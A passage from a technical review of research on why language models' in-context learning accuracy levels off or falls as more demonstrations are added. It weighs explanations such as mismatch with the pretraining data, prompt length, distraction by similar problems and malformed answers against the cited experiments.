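The correct continuation is B=127, C=136. The demonstrations show which letters to write and in what order, but the models have to learn the rules for the values in training. Without a demonstration, the models calculated values well when given the preceding steps, but almost never produced the right letters. One demonstration raised accuracy sharply, but accuracy levelled off or fell with two, three or four.

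Yin and Wang's explanation is close to the conjecture of Zhao and colleagues. One demonstration already shows the full order of the letters, so a second adds no information, only more text of an unfamiliar kind. If the chain has eight letters and the training fragments have at most three, every demonstration contains at least five more linked letters than any training fragment.

To test this, they shortened the test chains in four settings where accuracy had declined. For instance, the models trained on three-letter fragments of an eight-letter chain had to complete chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 letters. When the test chains were about as long as the fragments, accuracy did not fall after the first demonstration. The decline appeared as the test chains grew longer than the fragments.

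This varies the test prompts but not the training data. Longer chains also make the prompt longer and give the model more steps to get right, so mismatch isn't the only thing that changes. Models trained on fragments of different lengths provide some indirect evidence. The declines that Yin and Wang list occurred with 3-letter fragments for chains of 8 and 10, and 4-letter fragments for chains of 13 and 15. They also trained models on longer fragments of the same chains, such as 4 letters out of 8 and 6 out of 15, which are not on the list. If the list is complete, longer fragments prevented the decline.

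In all four settings, the fragments were also between 0.27 and 0.38 times as long as the chain. The models could complete whole chains only when this ratio was at least about 0.3, so the declines occurred in models that had barely acquired the skill. A better-trained model might not be so easily disrupted.

This is good evidence that the harm from unfamiliar content can build up with each demonstration. It is much weaker evidence about format, because the training sequences were already lists of demonstrations. There were at most four demonstrations, so we can't tell whether accuracy would have recovered with more.

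### An exact formula for unfamiliar tasks

The effect of unfamiliar tasks can be calculated exactly in a simple enough model. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, studied linear attention, the simplified network that Lee also used, on the same kind of task, with d numbers in each input and noise of variance ρ added to each answer. The task vectors vary more in some directions than in others. The matrix C_train records how much they vary in each direction during pretraining, and C_test does the same for the test. When d is large, the error is

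$$\text{error} \simeq e_{\text{scalar}} + e_{\text{misalign}}, \qquad e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K})$$

The first term depends on the overall size of the test tasks but not on their directions. The second is the alignment measure. The matrix 𝒦 comes from pretraining and gives the most weight to directions in which the pretraining tasks varied least. Letey and colleagues proved this for plentiful pretraining data and checked it numerically otherwise. 𝒦 also accounts for the limited number of tasks, prompts and examples used in pretraining.

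With unlimited pretraining data and tasks, the formula reduces to one that is easy to work out by hand:

$$\text{error} = \rho + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{\sigma}{\lambda_i+\sigma}\right)^{2} t_i + \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\sigma}\right)^{2} s\right]$$

Here λᵢ is how much the pretraining tasks vary in direction i, and tᵢ is how much the test tasks vary in that direction. The noise level σ is the sum of ρ and the average λᵢ, divided by the number of examples per input dimension in the training prompts. The noise level s is the same quantity for the test prompts, with tᵢ in place of λᵢ.

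The first part of the bracket is the error from misalignment. In a direction where the pretraining tasks hardly varied, the model has learned to give the demonstrations little weight, so it underestimates a test task that lies in that direction. The second part is the noise from having a limited number of demonstrations.

Suppose half the directions are common in pretraining (λ = 1.8) and half are rare (λ = 0.2). The training prompts have two examples per dimension, and ρ = 0.01. The test tasks have the same average size in every column of the table.

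| Demonstrations per input dimension | Error, common directions only | Error, same mix as pretraining | Error, rare directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

More demonstrations lower the error in every column because they shrink s and leave the error from misalignment unchanged. The error can't fall below a floor set by the mismatch, however many demonstrations are added. The full formula behaves the same way, and Letey and colleagues point out that a longer test prompt can only reduce the error. This kind of mismatch would therefore explain why accuracy levels off at a disappointing level, but it can't explain why accuracy falls as still more demonstrations are added.

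That could be a limitation of linear attention, so they also trained a two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention. They ranked many test distributions by the alignment measure and by the transformer's actual error. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean the same order. A cruder measure, which uses the inverse of C_train in place of 𝒦, reached 0.96, so most of the predictive success comes from the basic idea that directions rare in training lead to higher error. The experiment shows that alignment predicts error in a more realistic network. Because every prompt had 40 examples, it doesn't show that the network's error keeps falling as demonstrations are added.

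The theory also implies that the training data closest to the prompt is not always the best. In the table, test tasks in the common directions give less error than tasks that match the pretraining mix. When the model sees only a few different tasks in pretraining, concentrating them in the strongest directions can work better than copying the test distribution. For badly aligned tests, adding more pretraining tasks can even increase the error. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) presents a theory in which heavy-tailed pretraining distributions, where extreme tasks are fairly common, make a model better at choosing the right task for an unfamiliar prompt but worse at generalising when data are scarce.

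### Falling back on familiar functions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how models respond to demonstrations of a kind of function they were not trained on. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, they trained separate GPT-2 models from scratch on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, all with 20-dimensional inputs. Each model reached almost zero error on new functions of the kind it had trained on. Given enough demonstrations of another kind, it did about as well as the best-fitting function of its own kind. For example, when given quadratic data, the model trained on linear functions behaved like a linear regression fitted to that data.

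The errors of the linear and quadratic models peaked when the prompt held exactly 20 demonstrations of an unfamiliar function. The error of ordinary linear regression peaks there too. With 20 weights and 20 data points, regression can fit every point exactly, including the parts of the answers that no linear function can explain, but this takes extreme weights that predict new points badly. With more data, an exact fit is no longer possible, and the error falls again.

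This is very close to ordinary overfitting, except that the network's weights stay fixed. It can happen without an unfamiliar format, since the layout and inputs here were the same as in training and only the rule was new. The error fell again after 20 demonstrations, so a study that stopped there would have reported a late decline in performance. Language tasks have no obvious counterpart to the 20 dimensions, so it's hard to say where, or whether, the error would peak in a list of film reviews.

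Training on a mixture of all three kinds of function helped. On four new kinds, such as cubic functions, the mixed model did about as well as whichever single-kind model did best. Greater variety gave the model a better function to fall back on, but adding variety within one kind did not help it learn functions of another kind.

Wang and colleagues also used this method to study arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose use Pan and colleagues had treated as a sign of task learning. They built a task in which the model has to apply a linear function to each input and then find the label paired with the result. Only the model trained on the widest range of labels could handle unseen ones. Even that model failed when the function was quadratic, although the right label was almost certainly in the prompt. So the model could rename the outputs of a familiar rule, as in Gao and Gao's experiments,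 but could not learn a new rule.

Llama-3-8B behaved similarly. Wang and colleagues sorted random words into ten classes by applying a random linear function to the model's internal representations of the words. Llama's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, but it did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the same word and repeat its label. A GPT-2 model trained on the sorting task learned it well, so the task was learnable. In another test, the demonstrations gave the right answer spelled backwards, such as "evitisop" for "positive". Llama tended to reverse the word in the question instead, which is a more common task.

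These results support the part of Xie and colleagues' theory in which a model can only choose among tasks from its pretraining. They have less to do with format. Nobody controlled Llama's training data either, so it is an assumption, though a very reasonable one, that the random sorting rule was new to it.

### Tuning language models on long lists

*In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to bring a language model's training closer to many-shot prompts, and one of the earliest. Li, Gong and colleagues built EVALM, a model with an efficient form of attention, in sizes of 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. They pretrained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, four times the length GPT-3 could take. They then tuned copies of it on a large collection of instruction datasets, leaving out any of the same type as the test task.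 They tuned one copy on one-shot prompts, another on examples joined into lists that filled 8,192 tokens, and, for the smaller model only, a third on lists of up to 16,384 tokens.

On TREC, the question-sorting task, the small model's accuracy peaked within 128 demonstrations, or about 2,000 tokens, and then dropped quickly. Tuning on one-shot prompts did not change this, but tuning on lists raised the peak and made the drop less severe. With the longest lists, accuracy rose steadily to a peak at 768 demonstrations, or about 15,000 tokens, but still fell rapidly around 20,000 tokens.

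The next table covers all ten test datasets. It includes OPT, a model with ordinary attention that Li and colleagues tuned in the same ways, but on lists of only 2,048 tokens. The table shows the best accuracy on each dataset, averaged across the ten, and the average prompt length at which the model reached its best accuracy.

| Model | No tuning | One-shot prompts | Long lists |
|---|---|---|---|
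| OPT-350M | 51.7% at 585 tokens | 50.9% at 560 | 51.5% at 1,592 |
| EVALM-350M | 53.9% at 3,905 | 53.7% at 3,682 | 53.9% at 8,088 |
| OPT-1.3B | 55.3% at 665 | 54.5% at 670 | 54.8% at 1,810 |
| EVALM-1.3B | 57.0% at 7,337 | 56.9% at 8,141 | 59.4% at 12,558 |

Tuning on lists moved the peak to longer prompts in all four models. The comparison with one-shot tuning suggests that the lists made the difference, not the instructions or the extra training. But the peak was usually no higher, and only the largest EVALM clearly gained. The position of a peak is also unreliable, since the best point on a nearly flat curve can fall almost anywhere.

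The lists may have helped by making the format familiar or by teaching the model to cope with long prompts, and it is hard to tell which. One detail favours the first explanation. EVALM had already trained on 8,192-token sequences, so the early drop on TREC can't be due to an unfamiliar length, and lists of that same length were enough to reduce the drop. But a training sequence is often several short documents joined together, so the model may have had little practice in using text from thousands of tokens earlier. The lists would have provided that practice too.

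For the longest lists, length is the more likely explanation. The peak at 15,000 tokens was just below the length of the longest tuning sequences. The same tuned copy also became better at predicting the text of books, and did best at around 16,000 tokens, although books aren't written in the demonstration format.

Li and colleagues' results moderately support the mismatch explanation. Training OPT on prompt-like data delayed the decline in accuracy, as the explanation predicts, but did not eliminate it or raise the model's best accuracy. MetaICL, which was also trained on lists of demonstrations, levelled off instead of declining.

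In *More is not always better?*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the drop in accuracy to the training objective and the noise that builds up as demonstrations are added. The usual next-token objective doesn't require a model to do better with a hundred demonstrations than with none, so their method, DrICL, adds that aim. It also reweights the demonstrations during training so that noisy ones have less influence.

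Zhang and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 50 tasks for both tuning and testing, with 1 to 350 demonstrations in sequences of up to 8,000 tokens. They report significant improvements with many demonstrations, both on the kinds of tasks used in tuning and on other kinds. But DrICL changes both the training data and the objective. Tuning on this benchmark gets a model used to long lists under any objective, so the gain over an untuned model could come from familiarity with the format. Only the gain over a model tuned on the same lists with the usual objective can support their diagnosis.

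A method that involves no retraining supports the idea that some demonstrations deserve less weight. *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* (2023) assigns a weight to each demonstration in the prompt. As demonstrations were added, accuracy sometimes fell with ordinary prompting but improved steadily with weighting. Across four templates, weighting raised a 355-million-parameter model's accuracy by between 2 and 15 points. The model had the same training and read the same list of demonstrations with and without weighting, so the format can't have made good accuracy impossible. The weights might still have worked by reducing some harm that the format caused.

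Training on examples joined into a list can even work less well than training on them separately. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama3.2-3B on 20,000 separate six-digit additions and another on the same additions joined into a single long sequence. They then tested in-context learning on additions of six to ten digits. The joined version improved the model less, even though it looks more like a many-shot prompt. A single sequence gives the model far less variety in what comes before each example, and the researchers designed the joined version to produce a weaker model, so this isn't a fair test of format. But it does show that the loss of variety can outweigh any benefit from a familiar layout.

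*Mid-training* on questions and answers is now common, but declines persist in newer models. *AdapShot* (2026), which describes a way of choosing the number of demonstrations, tested openPangu-Embedded-1B on four tasks and found lower accuracy with 128 demonstrations than with 8 on all of them. On the worst task, the score was 68.7% with no demonstrations, 67.9% with 8 and 18.2% with 128. The result shows that current training practice hasn't removed the problem, but it doesn't show what caused the drop, because nobody varied this model's training data.

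### Pretraining text that resembles demonstrations

Tuning starts with a model that has already learned some way of processing prompts. Two studies changed the pretraining text instead. One damaged the parts that resemble demonstrations, and the other rearranged whole documents.

Chen and colleagues did the damage. They looked for parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template, such as "among Palestine" and "in Gaza", each a preposition followed by a place. To find them automatically, they trained a model for one small step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this helped it predict the later one:

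$$\alpha = \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(x_l \mid c_l)}{p_{\text{before}}(x_l \mid c_l)}$$

Here x_l is the last token of the later phrase and c_l is the text before it. The two probabilities come from the model after and before the training step, respectively. A large α means that learning the earlier phrase makes the later one easier to predict, just as one demonstration should help with the next.

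They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, and continued pretraining GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion weights on the altered text. Accuracy on simple in-context tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a word, fell by 51% in relative terms compared with models that continued on clean text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered accuracy by only 2%. The drop remained when they excluded plain repetitions of the same words. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, which may help explain how models learn to use demonstrations from far back in a prompt.

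This is strong evidence that in-context learning depends on demonstration-like patterns in ordinary text, and the random control rules out general damage as the main cause. However, the drop might have been smaller if the patterns had simply been left out. Putting a random token where a pattern should continue teaches the model that patterns break, and Chen and colleagues chose this method because it makes the model unlearn what it already knew. The experiment also tests how well models learn from demonstrations in general, and doesn't show whether more parallel structures in the training data would prevent a decline when a prompt contains many demonstrations.

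Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, changed almost nothing except the order of the training documents. Developers usually fill each training sequence with several short documents chosen at random, so the earlier ones don't help the model predict the later ones. Shi and colleagues placed related documents together. In their example, one document states that the World Cup had never awarded more than $10 million before 2022. If the next one gives the 2022 prize as $42 million, the model can learn to continue with "the highest so far".

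In one experiment, researchers linked each of 235 million web documents to its most similar neighbours, then traced a path through the links that visited every document once. They cut this path into sequences of 8,192 tokens and trained a language model on them. A comparison model with the same architecture was trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. With 32 demonstrations, the new model averaged 71.3% accuracy over seven classification datasets, compared with 66.0% for the comparison model. On film-review sentiment, the figures were 93.2% and 83.7%.

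Of all the experiments on language models, this one changes the least besides the order of the documents. Sequence length, the amount of text and the mix of documents stayed the same. It is less clear what the new order made more familiar to the model. The new sequences contain no more lists of questions and answers than the old ones did. If unfamiliar jumps between texts were the whole problem, the standard model should have been better prepared, because ordinary training sequences already have plenty of abrupt jumps between unrelated texts. The new order makes the text before a jump useful for predicting the text after it. This agrees with the GINC ablations, in which random transitions alone did not produce in-context learning.

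Other results suggest that the model trained on rearranged data made better use of earlier text in general. It improved at answering questions with retrieved documents in the prompt, but did no better, or slightly worse, when it had to answer from memory. When the prompt contradicted what it had learned in training, it was more likely to follow the prompt, scoring 45.8% against 39.6% on one test. Users usually want this, but by Lee's account, a model that relies more on its prompt can also lose more accuracy when the demonstrations don't suit the question.

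Variety in the training data mattered here too. A third model trained on sequences that combined each document with its nearest neighbours, with no limit on how often a document could appear. Documents that were neighbours of many others recurred many times, and accuracy with 32 demonstrations was 61.8%, lower than the standard model's. Near-duplicates were another problem, because a model can predict the second copy by repeating the first.

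Shi and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. The model trained on rearranged text kept what they describe as a consistent advantage as the number grew, and accuracy improved up to 32 demonstrations and then levelled off. A consistent advantage doesn't fit well with a mismatch that does more harm with each added demonstration, because reducing that harm should have widened the advantage. And since accuracy didn't decline, the experiment can't show that better-arranged text would prevent a decline.

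More recent work focuses less on the layout of the training text and more on what the text requires a model to do. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a model generates its own training sequences, which keep changing as it learns. It learned to infer a range of rules from examples, such as reversing a string or finding the largest number, while a model pretrained on sequences from random grammars mainly learned to recall paired items. Neither kind of data consists of natural documents, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of variety in the training data than about the effect of its resemblance to a prompt.

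*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a modern successor to these studies. The researchers designed prompts in which copying a nearby demonstration gives one answer and combining information from across the prompt gives another. About a third of the 17 models they tested preferred the copied answer. In matched training runs, adding synthetic documents that define what certain endings mean and later contain questions about them shifted models towards the answer reached by combining information.

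A second kind of training text, exercises made by rewriting real documents around definitions, improved accuracy when a prompt gave familiar labels new meanings. The two kinds of text helped on different tests, and neither shows a general improvement. Both required the model to use a definition from earlier in the text, which may be why Yang and colleagues' models came to rely more on the rules in the prompt, while MetaICL came to rely less on the link between inputs and answers.

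## Prompt length, distraction and malformed answers as competing causes

Adding demonstrations makes a prompt longer, gives the model more text to confuse with the question, and can change the form of its answer. Each of these effects could lower accuracy even in a model that handles lists well, and each should produce a different curve of accuracy against the number of demonstrations.

| Possible cause | Expected curve | When it is also a mismatch with the pretraining text |
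|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Little loss at first, then a late decline that begins at a similar number of tokens for short and long demonstrations | When the prompt is longer than most training sequences |
| Distraction | A decline that depends on how many demonstrations the model could copy from or mistake for the question, possibly starting with the first | When continuing the pattern would usually have been right in pretraining |
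| Malformed answers | A fall that follows the share of unreadable answers and disappears with more lenient scoring | When the unfamiliar prompt is what disrupts the answer |

### Holding the length fixed

A prompt with 50 demonstrations differs from one with 2 in both length and content. A third prompt can separate the two: 2 demonstrations plus enough neutral text to match the length of 50. If A stands for accuracy, then

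$$A_{50} - A_2 = \underbrace{(A_{2+\text{filler}} - A_2)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(A_{50} - A_{2+\text{filler}})}_{\text{content}}$$

Suppose accuracy is 80% with 2 demonstrations, 78% with the same 2 plus enough filler to match the length of a 50-demonstration prompt, and 70% with 50 demonstrations. Length then accounts for 2 points of the 10-point loss, and the content of the added demonstrations accounts for the other 8. This split depends heavily on the choice of filler, which is partly why two recent studies disagree about whether length matters.

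In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that a longer prompt can lower accuracy even when the model can retrieve the information it needs. They split each problem into its facts and its question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between them. Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, when they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, and when they put the facts right before the question. This last arrangement is closer to a many-shot prompt, where the new problem comes last and in one piece.

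Some larger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the multiple-choice questions and 7.0 on school mathematics, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. But Claude 3.5 fell 67.6 points to 14.6% on the multiple-choice questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The blank space must therefore have done something other than make the questions harder, such as cause Claude to give no usable answer.

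In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a simpler task. Each prompt contained one fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and asked for the code at the end. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence around the fact, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the correct code at least 96% of the time. When Liu filled the same space with statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%.

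The way attention works suggests why. The share of attention that a piece of evidence receives is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where s* is the score of the evidence and sⱼ are the scores of everything else. If the evidence scores 5 and a thousand irrelevant tokens score −3 each, the evidence still gets about 75% of the attention. A single rival with a score of 5 would reduce that to about 43%, and ten rivals to about 9%. In Liu's 126,473 trials, the attention left on the evidence explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in the models' losses, compared with 2% to 8% for length. Liu didn't alter the attention directly, so this is a correlation.

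In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, statements in the same format about other objects hardly lowered the probability of the right code, but a single statement giving the river another code lowered it a great deal. If the same holds for demonstrations, a long list should lower accuracy mainly when it contains answers that the model could wrongly give to the new question. That fits the contrast between classification and mathematics, because the label of a similar message to a bank is probably right for the new message too, while the answer to a similar mathematics problem is usually wrong.

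Liu also showed that masking is a poor control for length. Hiding the neutral text cut accuracy at 32,000 tokens to about half, while leaving it visible barely lowered accuracy. A masked prompt has a gap of thousands of positions between one visible token and the next, which never happens in training. Blank space has a similar problem, because thousands of blanks in a row are very strange text. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Some of the harm that Du and colleagues attribute to length may therefore come from a mismatch with the training data. But their essays also lowered accuracy, even though they were ordinary prose, and Liu tested visible filler only on models with at most 3 billion weights. Length could still matter for tasks that require reasoning.

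### Demonstrations replaced with random text

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) applies a length control directly to demonstrations. It tests the "distortion hypothesis", that demonstrations lower accuracy by pushing the model's internal state away from the right answer. If it were true, the models whose internal states moved furthest should lose the most accuracy.

Ovcharov tested 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on two tasks in Ukrainian: sorting 204 news texts into seven topics and predicting the outcomes of 196 court cases. The internal state h is the list of numbers that the network holds at the point where it is about to answer. Comparing its direction with and without demonstrations gives the representation shift:

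$$\text{shift}_{\text{demo}} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{zero-shot}}, h_{\text{demo}})$$

The prompts with demonstrations were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones, so some of this shift could come from length alone. To estimate how much, Ovcharov replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length and measured the shift again. The difference between the two shifts is the "content delta". Here are the results for five of the models.

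| Model | Shift with demonstrations | Shift with random text | Length share of the shift | Change in news accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 14% | +23.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 45% | +47.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 11% | +14.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 13% | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 79% | −2.5 |

Models with a larger content delta gained more from demonstrations on the news task (rank correlation +0.65). Llama 3.3 70B, the only model to lose accuracy on that task, had the smallest content delta of any transformer. Ovcharov concludes that the longer prompt caused most of the change in Llama's internal state, and that the model extracted little from the demonstrations.

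The correlation is weak evidence. It rests on only 10 models, because two of the 12 gave invalid answers, and its p-value of 0.043 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Without Granite, the correlation falls to 0.50. On the court cases it was 0.59, with a p-value of 0.074. Some of the gain probably has little to do with learning the topics. Mistral scored 6.9% with no demonstrations, about half of what guessing among seven topics would give, so the demonstrations may mainly have shown it how to answer.

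Controlling for length also changes the result less than Ovcharov suggests. The reported correlation between total shift and benefit was already positive (+0.20) before the control, so the distortion hypothesis had already failed, and the control did not reverse the sign, as Ovcharov says it did. The +0.20 is also a different kind of correlation from the +0.65 reported for content delta, which was calculated from ranks. Ranking the models by total shift as well gives about +0.42, so the control raises the correlation from about 0.42 to 0.65 in a sample of 10 models.

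Some of the paper's percentages don't match its own table. According to the abstract, length accounts for 40–79% of the shift, but the range in the table is 11–79%, and only three models are above 40%. Length therefore accounts for less than half of the shift in most of these models. The content share for Gemma is 14% in the text, but the table implies 88%. Subtracting one shift from another is also only a rough way to isolate the effect of content, because random text and demonstrations may move the internal state in different directions.

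Ovcharov used the random text to measure internal states but not accuracy, so the study can't show whether a longer prompt lowers accuracy. The declines it found were also very small. Llama's drop from 58.3% to 55.9% is five news texts out of 204, and its drop on the court cases is two out of 196. Neither drop is statistically significant.

Ovcharov used one further test to try to show that the demonstrations themselves had harmed Llama. Blocking attention from the final token to the demonstrations, while leaving every position in the prompt unchanged, raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.3%. That is seven more correct answers than without the block, and two more than with no demonstrations. Masking might have done some harm, as it did in Liu's tests, but this would make the gain harder to achieve. A bigger problem is that the question's tokens could still draw on the demonstrations and pass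 information to the final token. Ovcharov also ran this test on only one model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the compression may have caused the weakness.

Taken at face value, the masking result suggests that distraction was the cause, because accuracy recovered while the prompt stayed the same length. This is in tension with the claim that Llama barely processed the demonstrations' content.

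### Answering the wrong problem

Ministral-3-8B's 19-point loss on MATH500, described earlier, is a much larger effect. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues replaced the three random worked solutions with three that a search method picked for similarity to the question, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5%. The search drew on problems that the model had sometimes got wrong, and their solutions were longer, so the average prompt grew from about 3,900 tokens to 11,100. When they used only one of the longer solutions, to match the original prompt length, accuracy returned to 68.5%.

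They also counted how often the model answered one of the demonstrations instead of the new problem. The last column of this table shows how accurate the remaining replies were.

| Demonstrations | Average prompt tokens | Accuracy | Replies giving a demonstration's answer | Accuracy of the other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 87.5% | none possible | 87.5% |
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% | 80% |
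| 1 retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% | 80% |
| 3 retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% | 74% |

Ministral answered the wrong problem in nearly two-thirds of its replies to the longest prompt. When it answered the new problem, it was right 74% of the time, only six percentage points less than with the shorter prompts. So most of the drop in accuracy came from answering the wrong problem, and comparatively little from worse mathematics.

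Zhang and colleagues list both context length and distraction as causes, and the results suggest that they acted together. Three short solutions and one long one gave the same accuracy at the same total length, so the number of demonstrations alone can't be responsible. But going from one retrieved solution to three increases both the length of the prompt and the number of similar problems that can distract the model from the question. Padding the single solution with 7,000 tokens of neutral text would separate the two effects. Liu's evidence suggests that this padding would lower accuracy much less than two more solutions would.

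The effect also depends on the model. With three retrieved solutions, Gemma-4-E4B scored about four points lower than with random ones but six points higher than with none. Ministral had no trouble when Zhang and colleagues replaced the worked solutions with short written lessons that the model had drawn from earlier attempts, scoring 87.4% with three lessons picked at random. The lessons are much shorter and contain no complete problem that the model could answer by mistake.

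A second experiment in the study aimed to isolate the effect of prompt length. For each test problem, the researchers wrote a paraphrased version with its own worked solution, which served as an ideal demonstration. They then lengthened the prompt by repeating this demonstration or adding unrelated ones. In both cases, accuracy rose at first, then fell below its level with no demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length alone can cause this decline, since every repeated demonstration was a good one.

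However, repeating a demonstration does more than lengthen the prompt. Duplicates with identical final answers were removed, so copying the ideal demonstration's answer would usually be wrong, and each repetition makes the model more likely to copy it. The decline could therefore be the same failure as before, in which the model answers the demonstration instead of the test question. A series of identical problems is also unlike almost anything in pretraining, apart from text that keeps repeating itself.

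### More items or longer items

Another 2026 study, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados), found that extra length hardly mattered. The researchers gave 16 models a list of items and asked for a combined result, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when each was presented alone. The success rate declined slowly up to about 100 items and then fell sharply, and no model got more than 20% of its totals right with 2,000 items.

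One test of the role of length added sentences such as "The grass is green" to each item. This raised the average item from 136 to 326 tokens, but the success rate at any given number of items stayed about the same. Another test compared prompts made from naturally long items with prompts made from short ones. With the number of items fixed, the correlation between length and success was close to zero. Across all the prompts, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length.

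The kind of text added may explain why these results seem to contradict those from Ministral, where longer solutions coincided with a collapse. Sentences about grass contain nothing a model could mistake for a film review, whereas a worked solution ends in an answer that the model could wrongly give as its own. Both results fit the view that added text lowers accuracy when it competes with the question.

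This study provides only limited evidence about demonstrations, because its items are inputs that the model has to process, and the final total has to be exactly right. If a model judges each review correctly 99.9% of the time, it will make no mistakes on 100 reviews about 90% of the time, but on 1,000 reviews only about 37% of the time. The success rate would therefore fall as items were added, even if the model never became worse at judging them. A model doesn't have to solve the demonstrations in its prompt, so adding more of them doesn't necessarily have this effect.

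Prompt length had no effect in these tests, so a few thousand extra tokens are unlikely to harm current models by themselves, at least on easy tasks. This may not apply to code translation with 625 examples, because those prompts were far longer than any tested here.

### Collapse at the first demonstration

Prompt length can't explain why a model fails after a single demonstration. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested 11 open vision-language models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each demonstration was a small image with its label, and the model had to sort a new image into one of four categories.

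Qwen2-VL-2B identified 94% of a set of everyday photographs with no demonstrations and 43% with one. Its accuracy rose to 61% with two, then fell to 38% with 64. Every answer was a valid label, so malformed answers can't be the cause. In three of the models, including this one, the first demonstration accounted for 86–100% of the total drop in accuracy.

Copying explains nearly all of the first drop. With one demonstration, 83% of Qwen's answers repeated the label it had just seen. That label is right for about a quarter of the new images, so a model that repeats it this often can be right at most about 42% of the time, and Qwen scored almost exactly that. With more demonstrations, Qwen copied less often, but its accuracy recovered only partly and stayed below its zero-shot level. The curve therefore fits neither the early dip nor the late decline defined earlier.

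An abrupt loss at the first demonstration could also come from a one-time penalty for switching from a single question to a list. But on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the same model improved from 18% with no demonstrations to 29% with 16, even though those prompts were also lists. Rostami's explanation is that demonstrations help when they teach an answer format the model lacks and hurt when they interfere with something it already does well.

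The study also includes a training experiment relevant to format. Rostami added small sets of new weights, called adapters, to parts of Qwen2-VL-2B and trained them on prompts with eight demonstrations of simple shapes with arbitrary labels. An adapter on the link between the network's image and language parts raised accuracy on such prompts with 16 demonstrations from 39% to 91%. It also brought accuracy with ordinary labels back to about 99%. A larger adapter, trained only on shapes, improved the use of arbitrary labels for photographs from 34% to 71%.

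This result would be expected if the model had never learned to read lists of images and labels. But an adapter of similar size in the last third of the language layers, trained on the same prompts, reduced accuracy with arbitrary labels to 8%, so exposure to the format was not enough by itself. The training also rewarded the model for using the demonstrations, so it taught that skill as well as making the format familiar.

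### When the answer is unreadable

In Rostami's study, SmolVLM-500M and LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B declined for a different reason. They increasingly produced text that was not one of the four labels, and by the time their accuracy had collapsed, 90–98% of their answers were unusable. The SmolVLM models lost almost no accuracy at the first demonstration and then got worse gradually, which is the late decline one would expect from malformed answers. The evidence for this gradual pattern is thin, because the larger SmolVLM fell only from 80% to 73% on the photographs, and Rostami elsewhere counts it among the models that resist collapse.

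The samples are small throughout. Most of the comparisons between models used 25 test images per setting and two or three random seeds, so a single image changes a run's accuracy by four points. The most striking result for a leading model comes from one run, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% with no demonstrations to 12% with four, then partly recovered by eight. Rostami mentions that the leading models tended to give wordy answers. The test with arbitrary labels used a stricter one-word instruction, and Claude improved with demonstrations on that test. The ordinary test lacked that instruction, so unreadable answers may have contributed to the drop. The study does not report how many of Claude's answers were unreadable.

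Malformed answers are a symptom, so something else must cause them to become more common. A few demonstrations normally make them rarer by showing the model which answers are allowed. In the multi-instance study by Chen and colleagues, unreadable outputs became much more frequent above 200 items and reached nearly 30% at 2,000. The model also had to write a very long structured reply, because the task required a separate answer for every item. Honda and colleagues found in their cheat-sheet study that GPT-4.1 broke the required format more often with hundreds of demonstrations, even though its replies did not have to grow with the prompt.

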